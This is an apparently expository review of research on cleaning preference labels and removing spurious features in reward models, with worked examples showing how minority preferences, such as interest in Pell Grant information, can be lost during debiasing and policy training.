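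(r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν)

Suppose that 20% of users like an answer about the Pell Grant, and the assumed flip rate is 20% in each direction. Each like becomes 1.33 and each dislike becomes −0.33. The corrected share of users who like the answer is

(0.20 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.40) = 0

The same flip rates change other shares as follows:

| Recorded share who like the answer | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
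| 40% | 33% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 20% | 0% |
| 10% | −17% |

This calculation is correct if the flips are real. If a third of users like an answer and a fifth of all labels flip at random, 40% of the recorded labels are likes, and the formula recovers the third. But if 40% of users do like the answer, the formula understates their share. If the formula gives a negative share, which is impossible, the assumed flip rates are too high for that answer.

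Label correction also changes the reward model's score. Without correction, the best fit predicts that 20% of users will like the answer, which gives it a low but finite score. If correction reduces that share to zero, training can keep reducing the loss by lowering the score until something else stops it.

Using one pair of flip rates for every answer would be crude, so CleanRM estimates them separately for each answer:

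1. The developer obtains a small set of trusted labels, for example from an expert audit or from repeated annotation.
2. A small network reads a representation of the prompt and answer, and outputs the two flip rates.
3. The formula turns the other recorded labels into corrected ones.
4. A method called optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match the corrected examples with the trusted ones. A match costs more if the texts differ in meaning or the labels disagree.
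5. Training adjusts the flip rates to reduce the total cost.
6. The reward model then learns from a loss that uses these rates to undo the flips.

Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on the true labels if the flip rates are correct. They acknowledge that the noisy labels alone are generally not enough to determine those rates, so the method needs trusted labels.

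The people who supply the trusted labels therefore determine whether the minority's preference survives. If experts mark every answer about the grant as unwanted, the 20% of likes will count as flips under the rates that best match the experts' labels. If 20% of the trusted labels are likes, the corrected share will stay at 20%. Settling each trusted label by majority vote would remove much of the minority's influence. With five raters drawn at random from users who are split 80 to 20, the minority view would become the label only 5.8% of the time.

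Pan and colleagues' own examples show how this assumption can class reasonable disagreement as noise. In the first, a user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM, and one response changes the time to 2 PM, which almost any rater would reject. The second is a choice between practical help and empathetic reassurance. Pan and colleagues accept that both responses are appropriate and that neither quality always matters more, but they still take practical help to be the true preference, so the choices of raters who value reassurance count as noise. Raters who chose the wrong meeting time would probably withdraw that choice when asked, but raters who wanted reassurance would probably stand by theirs, so removing their preference would be wrong under the endorsement standard.

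### Labels that really are mistakes

Some labels need correcting. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from Chatbot Arena. One user asked whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. The rater chose a false proof over a correct counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13). In another comparison, the rater chose code that could not work over working code. Few people would defend these choices once they saw the error, and a reward model trained on enough such labels may learn to reward convincing mistakes.

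CleanRM is good at removing errors of a known kind. Pan and colleagues took three datasets of rated answers, turned the ratings into likes and dislikes, and set aside 5% of the training data as trusted labels. They then flipped some of the remaining labels and trained reward models on the result. The table shows the share of the variation in the original test labels that each model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

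| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One flip rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best competing method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

CleanRM also improved policy training. On HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, a policy trained with CleanRM scored 0.794 for safety, compared with 0.665 for one trained without correction.

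Every flipped label in the CleanRM experiments was an error by design. The experiments show that CleanRM can undo artificial errors, but they don't test what it does to the labels of users who disagree with the majority for good reasons.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method from the same group, SelectiveRM, which removes suspicious labels instead of correcting them. It also uses optimal transport, here to match the recorded labels with the model's predictions. The method only has to match a fixed share of the data, so it leaves out the labels that are hardest to match, which tend to be those that contradict the labels on similar texts. A rule of thumb is to leave out a share equal to the estimated error rate. If a developer estimated that rate at 20% in the Pell Grant example, the low-income students'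 labels would be the obvious ones to leave out, since each contradicts most of the labels on similar questions.

Estimates of the error rate in preference datasets can be very high. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, an automatic error finder, on five such datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The researchers describe the highest rates as severe corruption.

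Hidden context may also explain the apparent label errors in HH-RLHF, where a label can look wrong under one of the two criteria and be correct under the other. A tool that judges answers one at a time could also flag a correct label as an error when a good answer lost to an even better one. For their main experiments, Pan and colleagues chose the three datasets with the lowest estimated error rates and added artificial errors. They did not test SelectiveRM on the two datasets where real disagreement may be most common.

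### Filtering with an existing reward model

A simpler way to clean preference data is to discard every pair on which an existing reward model disagrees with the human preference. Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, tried this while building WorldPM, a reward model trained on votes from online forums. Because they expected the votes to contain many errors, they scored each pair with a 72-billion-parameter reward model and removed the pairs in which the answer with more votes scored lower. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining pairs.

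| Training data | Agreement with Chatbot Arena votes | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2% | 85.4% | 74.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange, filtered | 63.5% | 84.9% | 73.5% |

Filtering helped a lot on Quora but very little on Stack Exchange. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Stack Exchange's stricter quality control. A larger trial on Stack Exchange, which used two reward models as filters, also produced only modest gains.

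Wang and colleagues then trained models on the discarded pairs. The model trained on the pairs that the filter had rejected most strongly was right on only 15.8% of RewardBench, so reversing all its choices would have made it right on 84.2%. They conclude that the filter keeps whatever matches its own criteria, and that the discarded pairs are just as informative but reflect the opposite preferences. They now argue against filtering and recommend treating apparent contradictions in forum votes as genuine human preferences.

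The conclusion about the filter is sound, but the experiment can't show that the discarded preferences were genuine, because mistakes or pure chance could produce the same result. If people had voted by flipping coins, the filter would have kept the flips that happened to match its preferences and discarded the others. A model trained on the discarded flips would then have learned the reverse of the filter's preferences, much as the model in the experiment did.

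The coin-flip case also makes the improvement on Quora harder to interpret. The filtered flips would reflect only the larger model's predictions, and a smaller model could learn a lot from those. A higher score after filtering therefore doesn't show that the removed labels were wrong.

Another result from WorldPM gives a better reason to keep contradictory pairs. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. With more training data, it improved on the second group without getting worse on the first. Training on the exceptions apparently made it learn something better than a preference for length. This can work when the text shows why an exception is different, but not when the reason is hidden context, such as a user's income.

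### Keeping the disagreements

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison between people and an existing reward model, but keep the pairs that a filter would discard. They wanted a separate reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel. For each country, they started from a general reward model and took the preferences of that country's participants in PRISM. They removed the pairs on which the participants agreed with the general model, because the model could learn little about the country from them.

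Training a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project only on the disagreements lowered its average accuracy on a country's preferences to 46.9%, compared with 62.1% after ordinary training on all of the country's pairs. Accuracy rose from 27.4% to 63.0% on test pairs where the country's participants disagreed with the general model, but the small model had learned to contradict the general model even where the country agreed with it. This is much the same as the reversal Wang and colleagues found.

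The full method therefore gives strong disagreements less weight. In the basic version, the weight is p/(1 − p), with a maximum of 1, where p is the probability that the general model assigns to the answer a participant chose. The weight is 0.67 when p is 40%, 0.25 when p is 20%, and 0.05 when p is 5%.

After tuning, which included keeping some pairs with mild agreement, the method reached 63.4% on all of a country's preferences and 28.7% on the disagreements, each only 1.3 points above ordinary training. With a larger reward model, Tülu 3, no version beat ordinary training by more than 0.2 points on average.

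Oh and colleagues use the weighting to avoid models skewed towards a country's most extreme opinions. They also argue that a choice is more likely to be an error when it contradicts a strong consensus. They don't assume that the general model is right, but one trained mostly on high-income users might predict with high confidence that nobody wants to read about the Pell Grant. A low-income student's choice would then have almost no weight. In the examples they examined, the choices with high weights often concerned tone, style or depth of explanation, which may be easier to accommodate than a need that most users don't share.

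### Separate rewards for known groups

If developers know which group each rater belongs to, they don't have to combine everyone's preferences into one score. MaxMin-RLHF trains one reward model per group, then trains the policy to raise the average reward of whichever group is worst off. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, show that this method performs poorly when the worst-off group is also small, because that group's reward model has little data to learn from.

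In their alternative, all groups share one layer of the reward model. This layer learns a set of traits from everyone's labels, and each group has its own weights on those traits. In their analysis, the error bound for a separate reward model shrinks with the square root of the group's own number of labels, while the bound with a shared layer shrinks with the square root of the total number. For a group that provides 1% of the labels, the bound with a shared layer is ten times smaller, other things being equal.

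Mukherjee and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated groups. In a film-review task, the majority wanted concise text and the minority wanted text that was positive and concise. In a grade-school mathematics task, the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. Both groups also gave some weight to correctness. The table shows how well the trained policies satisfied the minority, on a scale from 0 to 1.

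| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, separate rewards | Mathematics, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Policies trained with the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so the smallest minorities still lost a good deal.

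Sharing helped minorities of every size when the groups had a major preference in common. On mathematics, where the groups mostly wanted opposite things, it helped minorities of up to 10% but did slightly worse than separate rewards for larger ones. A larger minority may have enough data of its own, while a shared layer mixes in preferences the minority doesn't hold. But the scores with separate rewards fell from 0.239 to 0.137 when the minority grew from 1% to 5%, which extra data should not cause, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the pattern.

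Even perfect rewards for each group don't determine what a policy should do for everyone. In the Pell Grant example, suppose both groups have a reward of 0 when the chatbot leaves the grant out, and mentioning it gives high-income users −1 and low-income users 20. A policy that maximizes the worst-off group's reward would never mention the grant, because doing so lowers that reward from 0 to −1. If low-income users instead start at −20 because they don't know how to pay for college, and mentioning the grant raises them to 0, the same rule would have the policy mention it about 95% of the time. Each group's comparisons are identical in the two cases, because adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change its choices. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the groups' rewards on a common scale, but real preference pairs don't provide one.

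### Sets of rewards that match the disagreement

Developers often don't know who belongs to which group. They can instead train a set of reward functions whose disagreements match those among the raters. Such a set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the share of reward functions that favour an answer equals the share of raters who prefer it. In the Pell Grant example, a calibrated set of five reward functions would have one that favours the information and four that don't.

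Cleaning the labels first would defeat the purpose, because a calibrated set would reproduce the corrected share, which was zero in the earlier calculation.

A calibrated set also doesn't necessarily show which preferences belong to the same people. Suppose 20% of raters want the grant mentioned and 20% want a list of application deadlines. If each comparison tests only one feature, a set of five reward functions is calibrated whether one function favours both features or two functions each favour a different one. Only the first kind of set represents a group of students who want both, and the shares from these comparisons don't show whether such a group exists.

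### When the policy drops a preference that the reward model kept

A policy can also lose a minority preference when the reward model has recorded it correctly. Suppose the reward model scores the answer that includes the Pell Grant information 1.39 points below the one that omits it, and so correctly predicts that 20% of raters will choose the first answer. The starting policy writes each answer half the time.

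The trained policy mentions the grant less often as β, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, gets smaller. The ideal policy mentions it 20% of the time at a β of 1, 6% at 0.5, and about one time in a million at 0.1. In what researchers call preference collapse, the policy almost always writes the majority's answer, even though the reward model still predicts that one rater in five would choose the other.

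If a minority preference is lost because the policy collapsed, the developer can keep the reward model and retrain the policy with a higher β or a different objective. If label cleaning has reduced the preference's recorded share to zero, the reward model no longer contains it. A higher β may then keep the policy closer to its starting behaviour, but to recover the preference the developer has to go back to the original labels, if they still exist.

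A calibrated set of rewards can avoid collapse across a group of policies. If the developer trains one policy on each of the five reward functions and assigns users to them at random, about 20% of conversations will include the information. This reproduces the raters' disagreement, but most low-income students will still not see the information.

| How the chatbot handles the grant | Average benefit per user |
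|---|---|
| Never mentions it | 0 |
| Mentions it in a random 20% of conversations | 0.64 |
| Always mentions it | 3.2 |
| Mentions it only to users who benefit | 4.0 |

In this example, finding out which users want the information is much more useful than matching the share of raters who want it. The chatbot could find out by asking students whether they need help paying for college.

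## Simplicity and the groups harmed when a feature is removed

Cleaning labels discards what particular people chose. Removing a feature can also do harm, even when the model can get all of that feature's information from elsewhere. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) showed that such a removal can raise error, and that it can help some groups while hurting others. Their result is about regression and classifiers, not reward models.

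Researchers already had two explanations for why accuracy falls when a feature is removed. The remaining features may be too noisy to predict the target alone, or the removal may damage them. Stanford AI Lab's article on the study illustrates the second with recognising a sport from a photograph, where hiding the athlete's gender can also blur the weights and the bar. Khani and Liang excluded both explanations by choosing a setting where the core features determine the target exactly, and where the spurious feature is a fixed combination of core features that a developer can delete without damaging them.

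### The smallest-norm solution

When a linear model has more features than training examples, many sets of weights usually fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the solution with the lowest sum of squared weights, called the smallest-norm solution. Like pruning, minimizing the norm is a form of simplicity. The smallest-norm solution gives no weight to directions in which the training examples never varied.

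Khani and Liang's example has three core features, z₁, z₂ and z₃, each with a true weight of 2, so the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example is z = [1, 0, 0], for which s is 1 and the target is 2.

Without s, the smallest-norm solution puts a weight of 2 on the first feature, so the sum of squared weights is 4. With s, it puts 1 on the first feature and 1 on s, which fits equally well and lowers the sum to 2. Since s is a combination of the core features, its weight of 1 adds [1, 2, −2] to their weights.

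| Effective weight on | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model with s | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Model without s | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The model with s happens to be exactly right about the second feature, although it never saw that feature vary. It is badly wrong about the third. Removing s sets both weights to zero, which hurts groups that vary mainly on the second feature and helps groups that vary mainly on the third. (Khani and Liang's text names the two groups the other way round, but their error formula gives this result.)

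For a whole group, let Σ₂₂ and Σ₃₃ be the average squares of the second and third features, and Σ₂₃ the average of their product. The mean squared error is 16Σ₃₃ with s and 4Σ₂₂ + 8Σ₂₃ + 4Σ₃₃ without it. Removal therefore lowers the error when

Σ₂₂ + 2Σ₂₃ < 3Σ₃₃

If the two features are uncorrelated, removal hurts only groups in which Σ₂₂ is more than three times Σ₃₃. The training example doesn't show which groups those are.

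### Why balanced data are not enough

A common precaution is to balance the data so that the spurious feature appears equally often with each label. Balancing doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore the feature or that removing it will help.

Suppose ten toxic comments and ten harmless ones all mention the same identity term, such as "gay". Each toxic comment contains only that term and the same insult. Each harmless comment contains only the term and one word that no other comment uses. The rest of the data uses different words. If toxic comments have a target of 1 and harmless ones −1, the smallest-norm solution puts 1.75 on the insult, −0.25 on each of the ten separate words and −0.75 on the identity term. Putting weight on the one shared term increases the norm less than putting larger weights on ten separate words. The term therefore counts as evidence that a comment is harmless,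 even though it appeared equally often in both kinds.

Suppose a new comment contains the term and otherwise only unfamiliar words. The model scores it −0.75, or probably harmless. With the term removed, the score is 0, or undecided. This makes the score more accurate if one of the unfamiliar words is a new insult, but less accurate if they are all harmless. Balancing controls how often the feature and the label occur together, but not how easily other features explain each label or what future comments will contain.

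Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature can lower the error on one test set and raise it on another, even when both test sets have the same pattern of spurious values and targets as the training set. Their proof covers linear regression with at least four core features and fewer examples than features. For any pattern in which the spurious values and the targets are not multiples of each other, they can construct a training set and two test sets that show this effect.

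### Lipstick, earrings and toxic comments

Khani and Liang tested non-linear models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained small neural networks on 1,000 labelled photographs to predict whether the person was wearing lipstick. One version also received a yes-or-no input for earrings. Removing the feature meant withholding this input but leaving the photograph unchanged. Among celebrities with earrings, almost five times as many wore lipstick as did not. The results are averages over 50 runs, and the last column shows results for a remedy that also uses unlabelled photographs.

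| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with earrings entry | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Overall accuracy fell by one point, but it fell by 10.9 points for people wearing both and rose by 25.8 points for people wearing only earrings. Accuracy fell for the groups that followed the usual pattern and rose for those that broke it. The smallest group gained the most, so the harm from removing a feature does not always fall on a minority.

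Removing the entry also had a benefit. When the experimenters set the entry to whichever value was worse for each person, the first network's accuracy fell to 66.7%, while the network without the entry was unaffected.

The toxic-comment experiment used Wikipedia comments containing any of 17 identity terms. Khani and Liang trained a logistic regression on 500 labelled comments, with the terms either visible or replaced by a placeholder. Hiding the terms lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Khani and Liang also split the comments into 34 groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each term. The accuracy gap between the best and worst toxic groups shrank from 70.1 points to 28.4, and the gap between the best and worst non-toxic groups shrank from 20.5 to 1.8.

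The largest changes were for comments containing "gay", where accuracy rose by 19 points on non-toxic comments and fell by 40 points on toxic ones. The smallest-norm explanation probably doesn't account for all of that fall. Khani and Liang found biased labels, such as a toxic label on "username is gay", and comments whose toxicity depended on which identity term they used. So the word was a partly genuine feature, and some of the accuracy was lost because the classifier stopped matching labels that few people would defend.

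A third experiment supports the smallest-norm explanation more directly. The task was to name a handwritten digit shown beside a second digit, which matched it 90% of the time. Withholding the second digit's label lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1% with 1,000 training examples, and the gap shrank as the training set grew. The gap should shrink this way if removal lowers accuracy because of directions that the data haven't covered.

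Removing one spurious feature can also increase a model's reliance on another. Suppose a second spurious feature also equals 1 in the single training example from earlier. The smallest-norm solution then gives each spurious feature a weight of 2/3, and deleting one raises the other's weight to 1. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a lipstick model that also had the earrings entry, accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Reliance can also move to other features during policy training. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) proves a related result for genuine features: removing them raises the weight on a spurious feature that correlates positively with their contribution. Deleting a partly genuine feature could therefore make a model more dependent on spurious ones.

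### Self-training on unlabelled data

Khani and Liang's remedy is robust self-training, which works in three steps:

1. Train a model that uses the spurious feature on the labelled examples.
2. Use that model to predict targets for a large set of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a new model, without the spurious feature, on the labelled examples and the predictions together.

In the linear case, with more independent unlabelled examples than features, the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the old one. In the three-feature example, it learns the weights [2, 2, −2] without using s. It keeps the correct weight on the second feature but also the wrong weight on the third.

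On CelebA, by contrast, self-training with 50,000 unlabelled photographs recovered most of the loss in overall accuracy, but accuracy for people wearing both lipstick and earrings recovered only 1.1 of the 10.9 points lost. Overall accuracy recovered mainly because accuracy for the largest group rose by 1.4 points. On toxic comments, accuracy rose from 89.0% to 89.6%, recovering about half of what was lost when the feature was removed.

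Unlabelled data are easy to get for reward models, since a policy can generate any number of unrated answers. The third step is difficult because it needs a version of each answer with the feature hidden. A separate entry for earrings is easy to withhold, but an answer's length can't be hidden without changing the answer.

### Regularisation and simple features

Models can rely on features that add nothing even when data isn't scarce. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights to the training loss. To measure reliance on a photograph's background, they replace the object in front of it with an unrelated one and calculate how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label. When there are more examples than features, this reliance is zero on average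 without the penalty, but adding the penalty creates it.

Suppose the target equals a core feature x, and a spurious feature s has a correlation of 0.8 with x. Both features have a variance of 1, and data are unlimited. Without a penalty, s gets no weight. With a strong L2 penalty (λ = 1), the best weights are 0.40 on x and 0.24 on s, because splitting the weight between them lowers the sum of squared weights.

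| Case (true target is 1) | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 and s = 1 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| x = 1 and s = −1 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Removing s hurts cases that follow the usual pattern and helps those that break it, as in CelebA. It also raises the average squared error from 0.18 to 0.25. The data here cover every direction, so the penalty alone is enough to make removal increase the error.

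Bombari and Mondelli also show how reliance on a feature depends on its simplicity, which they measure by the largest eigenvalue of its covariance (its variance in the direction where it varies most). If s in the small case varies twice as widely but has the same correlation with x, a change of one standard deviation in s moves the prediction by 0.43, up from 0.24. A feature that varies more needs less weight to have the same effect, so the penalty favours it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) finds a similar effect in a neural network, which learns a simple shortcut before a target that depends on two inputs in combination.

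Ordinary tuning doesn't remove this reliance. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough data and some conditions on the core features, the penalty λ with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance is positive and still increases with λ. A developer who chooses λ by accuracy on held-out data from the same source will therefore choose some reliance on the spurious feature. Very wide models in which only the last layer learns behave as if they had a penalty even when λ is zero.

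Holstege, Wouters and colleagues turn this analysis into a general debiasing rule in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). Whitening rescales a model's internal features so that every direction has the same variance. This removes the advantage of simple features without requiring anyone to specify a bias. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, whitening raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy by 13.5 points.

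The rule assumes that simple features tend to be spurious, the opposite of a prior that favors simple functions. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can be false. Whitening made no significant difference when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another and the supposedly spurious feature was a negation word. They suggest that negation words may not be simple features, and that a classifier may need them for the task. For example, judging whether "the shop is not open" follows from another sentence requires noticing the "not".

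### What would have to hold for a reward model

An ordinary reward model ends in a linear scoring layer, which computes the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the language model's internal representation h. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, analyse how this layer learns. They assume that the representation stays fixed and that some set of weights u ranks every training pair correctly. Gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss then converges, up to scale, to the solution of

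minimise ‖u‖², subject to u·(h_chosen − h_rejected) ≥ 1 for every pair

This is again a smallest-norm rule, applied to differences between answers. Suppose the only training pair differs by 1 on the first core feature and by 1 on s. The scoring layer then ranks answers using weights [1, 1, −1] on the three core features with s, and [1, 0, 0] without it. If people value all three features equally, the layer with s correctly ranks every new pair that differs only on the second feature and misranks every new pair that differs only on the third. Without s, it gives both answers the same score in either kind of pair.

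The result carries over in this form only if the comparison pairs leave some directions of the representation uncovered, which is unlikely for a scoring layer trained on a large dataset. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model represents an answer with 4,096 numbers, and even the fairly small WebGPT dataset has almost five times as many comparisons. With that many pairs, contradictory judgments from raters also make a perfect fit less likely.

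Reward models for individual users are more exposed to this problem. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that a reward model trained only on one user's choices needs over 500 comparisons to reach full performance, and even 500 comparisons can't cover 4,096 directions. The approach in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reduces this risk by learning a set of features from many users and then fitting only a few weights for each new user. The ridge version of the problem can occur even when the data cover every direction, so penalties on large weights could have similar effects in a reward model shared by all users.

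The representation must also stay fixed, but developers usually train the whole network, which may learn to reconstruct a removed feature from what remains. Razin and colleagues' predictions still held when they trained all the parameters, but their experiments tested sensitivity to wording, not the removal of a feature.

The choice of optimiser can also affect which groups gain and lose. Developers often train with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, for linear classifiers, Adam favours the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible, rather than the one with the lowest sum of squared weights. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) reports that when Adam uses one example per step, its solution depends on the dataset and can match that of gradient descent. In the example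 with one pair, Adam would also split the weight equally between the first feature and s, so the same groups would gain and lose, but with more pairs the groups could differ.

Finally, Khani and Liang retrain the model after removing the feature. Fein and colleagues instead deleted the length direction from finished reward models and left the scoring layer unchanged, so they did not fit a new smallest-norm solution. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 across their five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

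The same approach worked less well for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce the reward for agreeing with users who were wrong without also reducing it for agreeing with users who were right, or introducing some other drawback. They attribute this to an overlap between agreement and useful signals in the representation. This is the older explanation, that removing one feature damages others, and it doesn't depend on a shortage of data or on smallest-norm training.

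## Detecting a lost preference after debiasing

Developers usually judge a debiased reward model by its accuracy on held-out preference pairs, but that accuracy can rise while a preference disappears. Suppose one preference decides 5% of the pairs, and debiasing lowers accuracy on those pairs from 80% to 30% while raising it by 3 points on the rest. Overall accuracy changes by

0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 50 = +0.35 points

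The debiased model looks slightly better, although it now usually prefers the answer that these raters rejected.

A developer who knew which pairs to check would notice the loss immediately. In a test set of 2,000 pairs, 100 would involve the preference, and accuracy on those 100 has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, far less than the 50-point fall. Finding a loss therefore depends largely on knowing which pairs to check. It also depends on which answers the developer tests, because a trained policy may write answers quite unlike those in the test set.

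### Six outcomes of correcting one bias

Lamparth and colleagues analyse this difference between the answers a developer tests and the answers a policy writes. They compare two ideal policies that start from the same language model, one trained on the original reward and the other on the reward after correcting for a single bias, such as length. They classify the result by what happens to the true reward (how good the answers really are) and by whether the average level of any other spurious feature changes.

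| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

The true reward is a total, so people can lose something they value in any of these six cases. A correction that removes a lot of padding and a little thoroughness raises the total and counts as successful.

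Lamparth and colleagues propose applying only a fraction of the correction to test whether an overcorrection was merely too strong or removed real information. If half the correction raises the true reward but the full correction lowers it, the full correction was too strong. If every fraction lowers the true reward, a smaller correction won't help.

The outcome can also depend on the answers the developer used to estimate the correction. In one simulation, the researchers changed only the average level of the targeted feature in those answers, and the estimated correction changed sign. The outcome moved from harmful substitution to contaminated success. Real datasets differ in comparable ways. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding that a rule favouring neutrality over information matches 58.0% of the relevant human labels in PRISM but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena data.

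### Why audit scores can't separate the outcomes

An audit set is a fixed collection of answers on which developers test a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from an audit set can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

Their proof uses an example in which each answer has three features, called length, confidence and quality here. People value only quality:

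- True reward = quality
- Original reward = length + confidence + quality
- Corrected reward = confidence + quality

The features in the audit set are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correction raises the reward's correlation with quality from 0.58 to 0.71, so it looks like an improvement.

The effect on a policy depends on how the features go together in the starting policy's own answers. If the features there follow a normal distribution, training on a reward shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with that reward, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average quality by

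−(covariance of length and quality)/β

and changes average confidence in the same way. The proof keeps the audit set, the rewards and β fixed, and varies only the starting policy. With β at 1 and every feature's variance at 1, the four cases are:

| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
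| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Substitution | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

If the starting policy's longer answers tend to be better, rewarding length also raises quality, so removing that reward lowers quality. If they tend to be worse, removing the reward helps. The audit scores are identical in all four cases because they contain no information about the starting policy.

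"Substitution" doesn't quite fit this case, because confidence falls. Lamparth and colleagues count either a rise or a fall in another spurious feature as substitution. The proof would also work with a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, and confidence would then rise.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on policy training as halving β. Corrections usually change the scale, so two reward models with the same accuracy can produce different policies.

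The theorem requires the audit answers to differ from the starting policy's answers. If the audit set is a sample from the starting policy and β is known, an auditor can weight each answer by e^(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy would write. The estimate is unreliable when the trained policy often writes answers that the starting policy rarely writes, which is likely for rare qualities.

### What evidence is enough

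In a companion theorem, Lamparth and colleagues prove that an auditor can identify the outcome by also measuring the true reward and every other spurious feature in answers from both trained policies. The theorem is close to true by definition, since these measurements define the outcomes. It also assumes that the auditor has a complete list of spurious features, and a developer who relies on a debiasing prior usually doesn't have one.

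As a practical test, Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers try each correction with at least two unrelated starting policies, using either a short training run or best-of-N selection, which generates several answers to each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers would then report changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and the scale of the scores. The researchers acknowledge that this can rule out substitution only among the features measured.

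Their data show why these features belong together. They collected 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty could make a policy more sycophantic.

### A length penalty and two published corrections

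To test for substitution in a real training run, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens and ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
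| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test didn't change, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the damage. Sycophancy didn't change significantly either. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels after training without the penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

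Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, with overconfidence replacing length. But many people want an assistant to say when it is unsure, which takes words, so the length penalty may also have removed something valuable. The penalty was also severe. At the strongest setting, cutting 25 tokens raised an answer's score by 2 points, about the lead of an answer that raters choose 88% of the time. A milder correction might have done much less harm.

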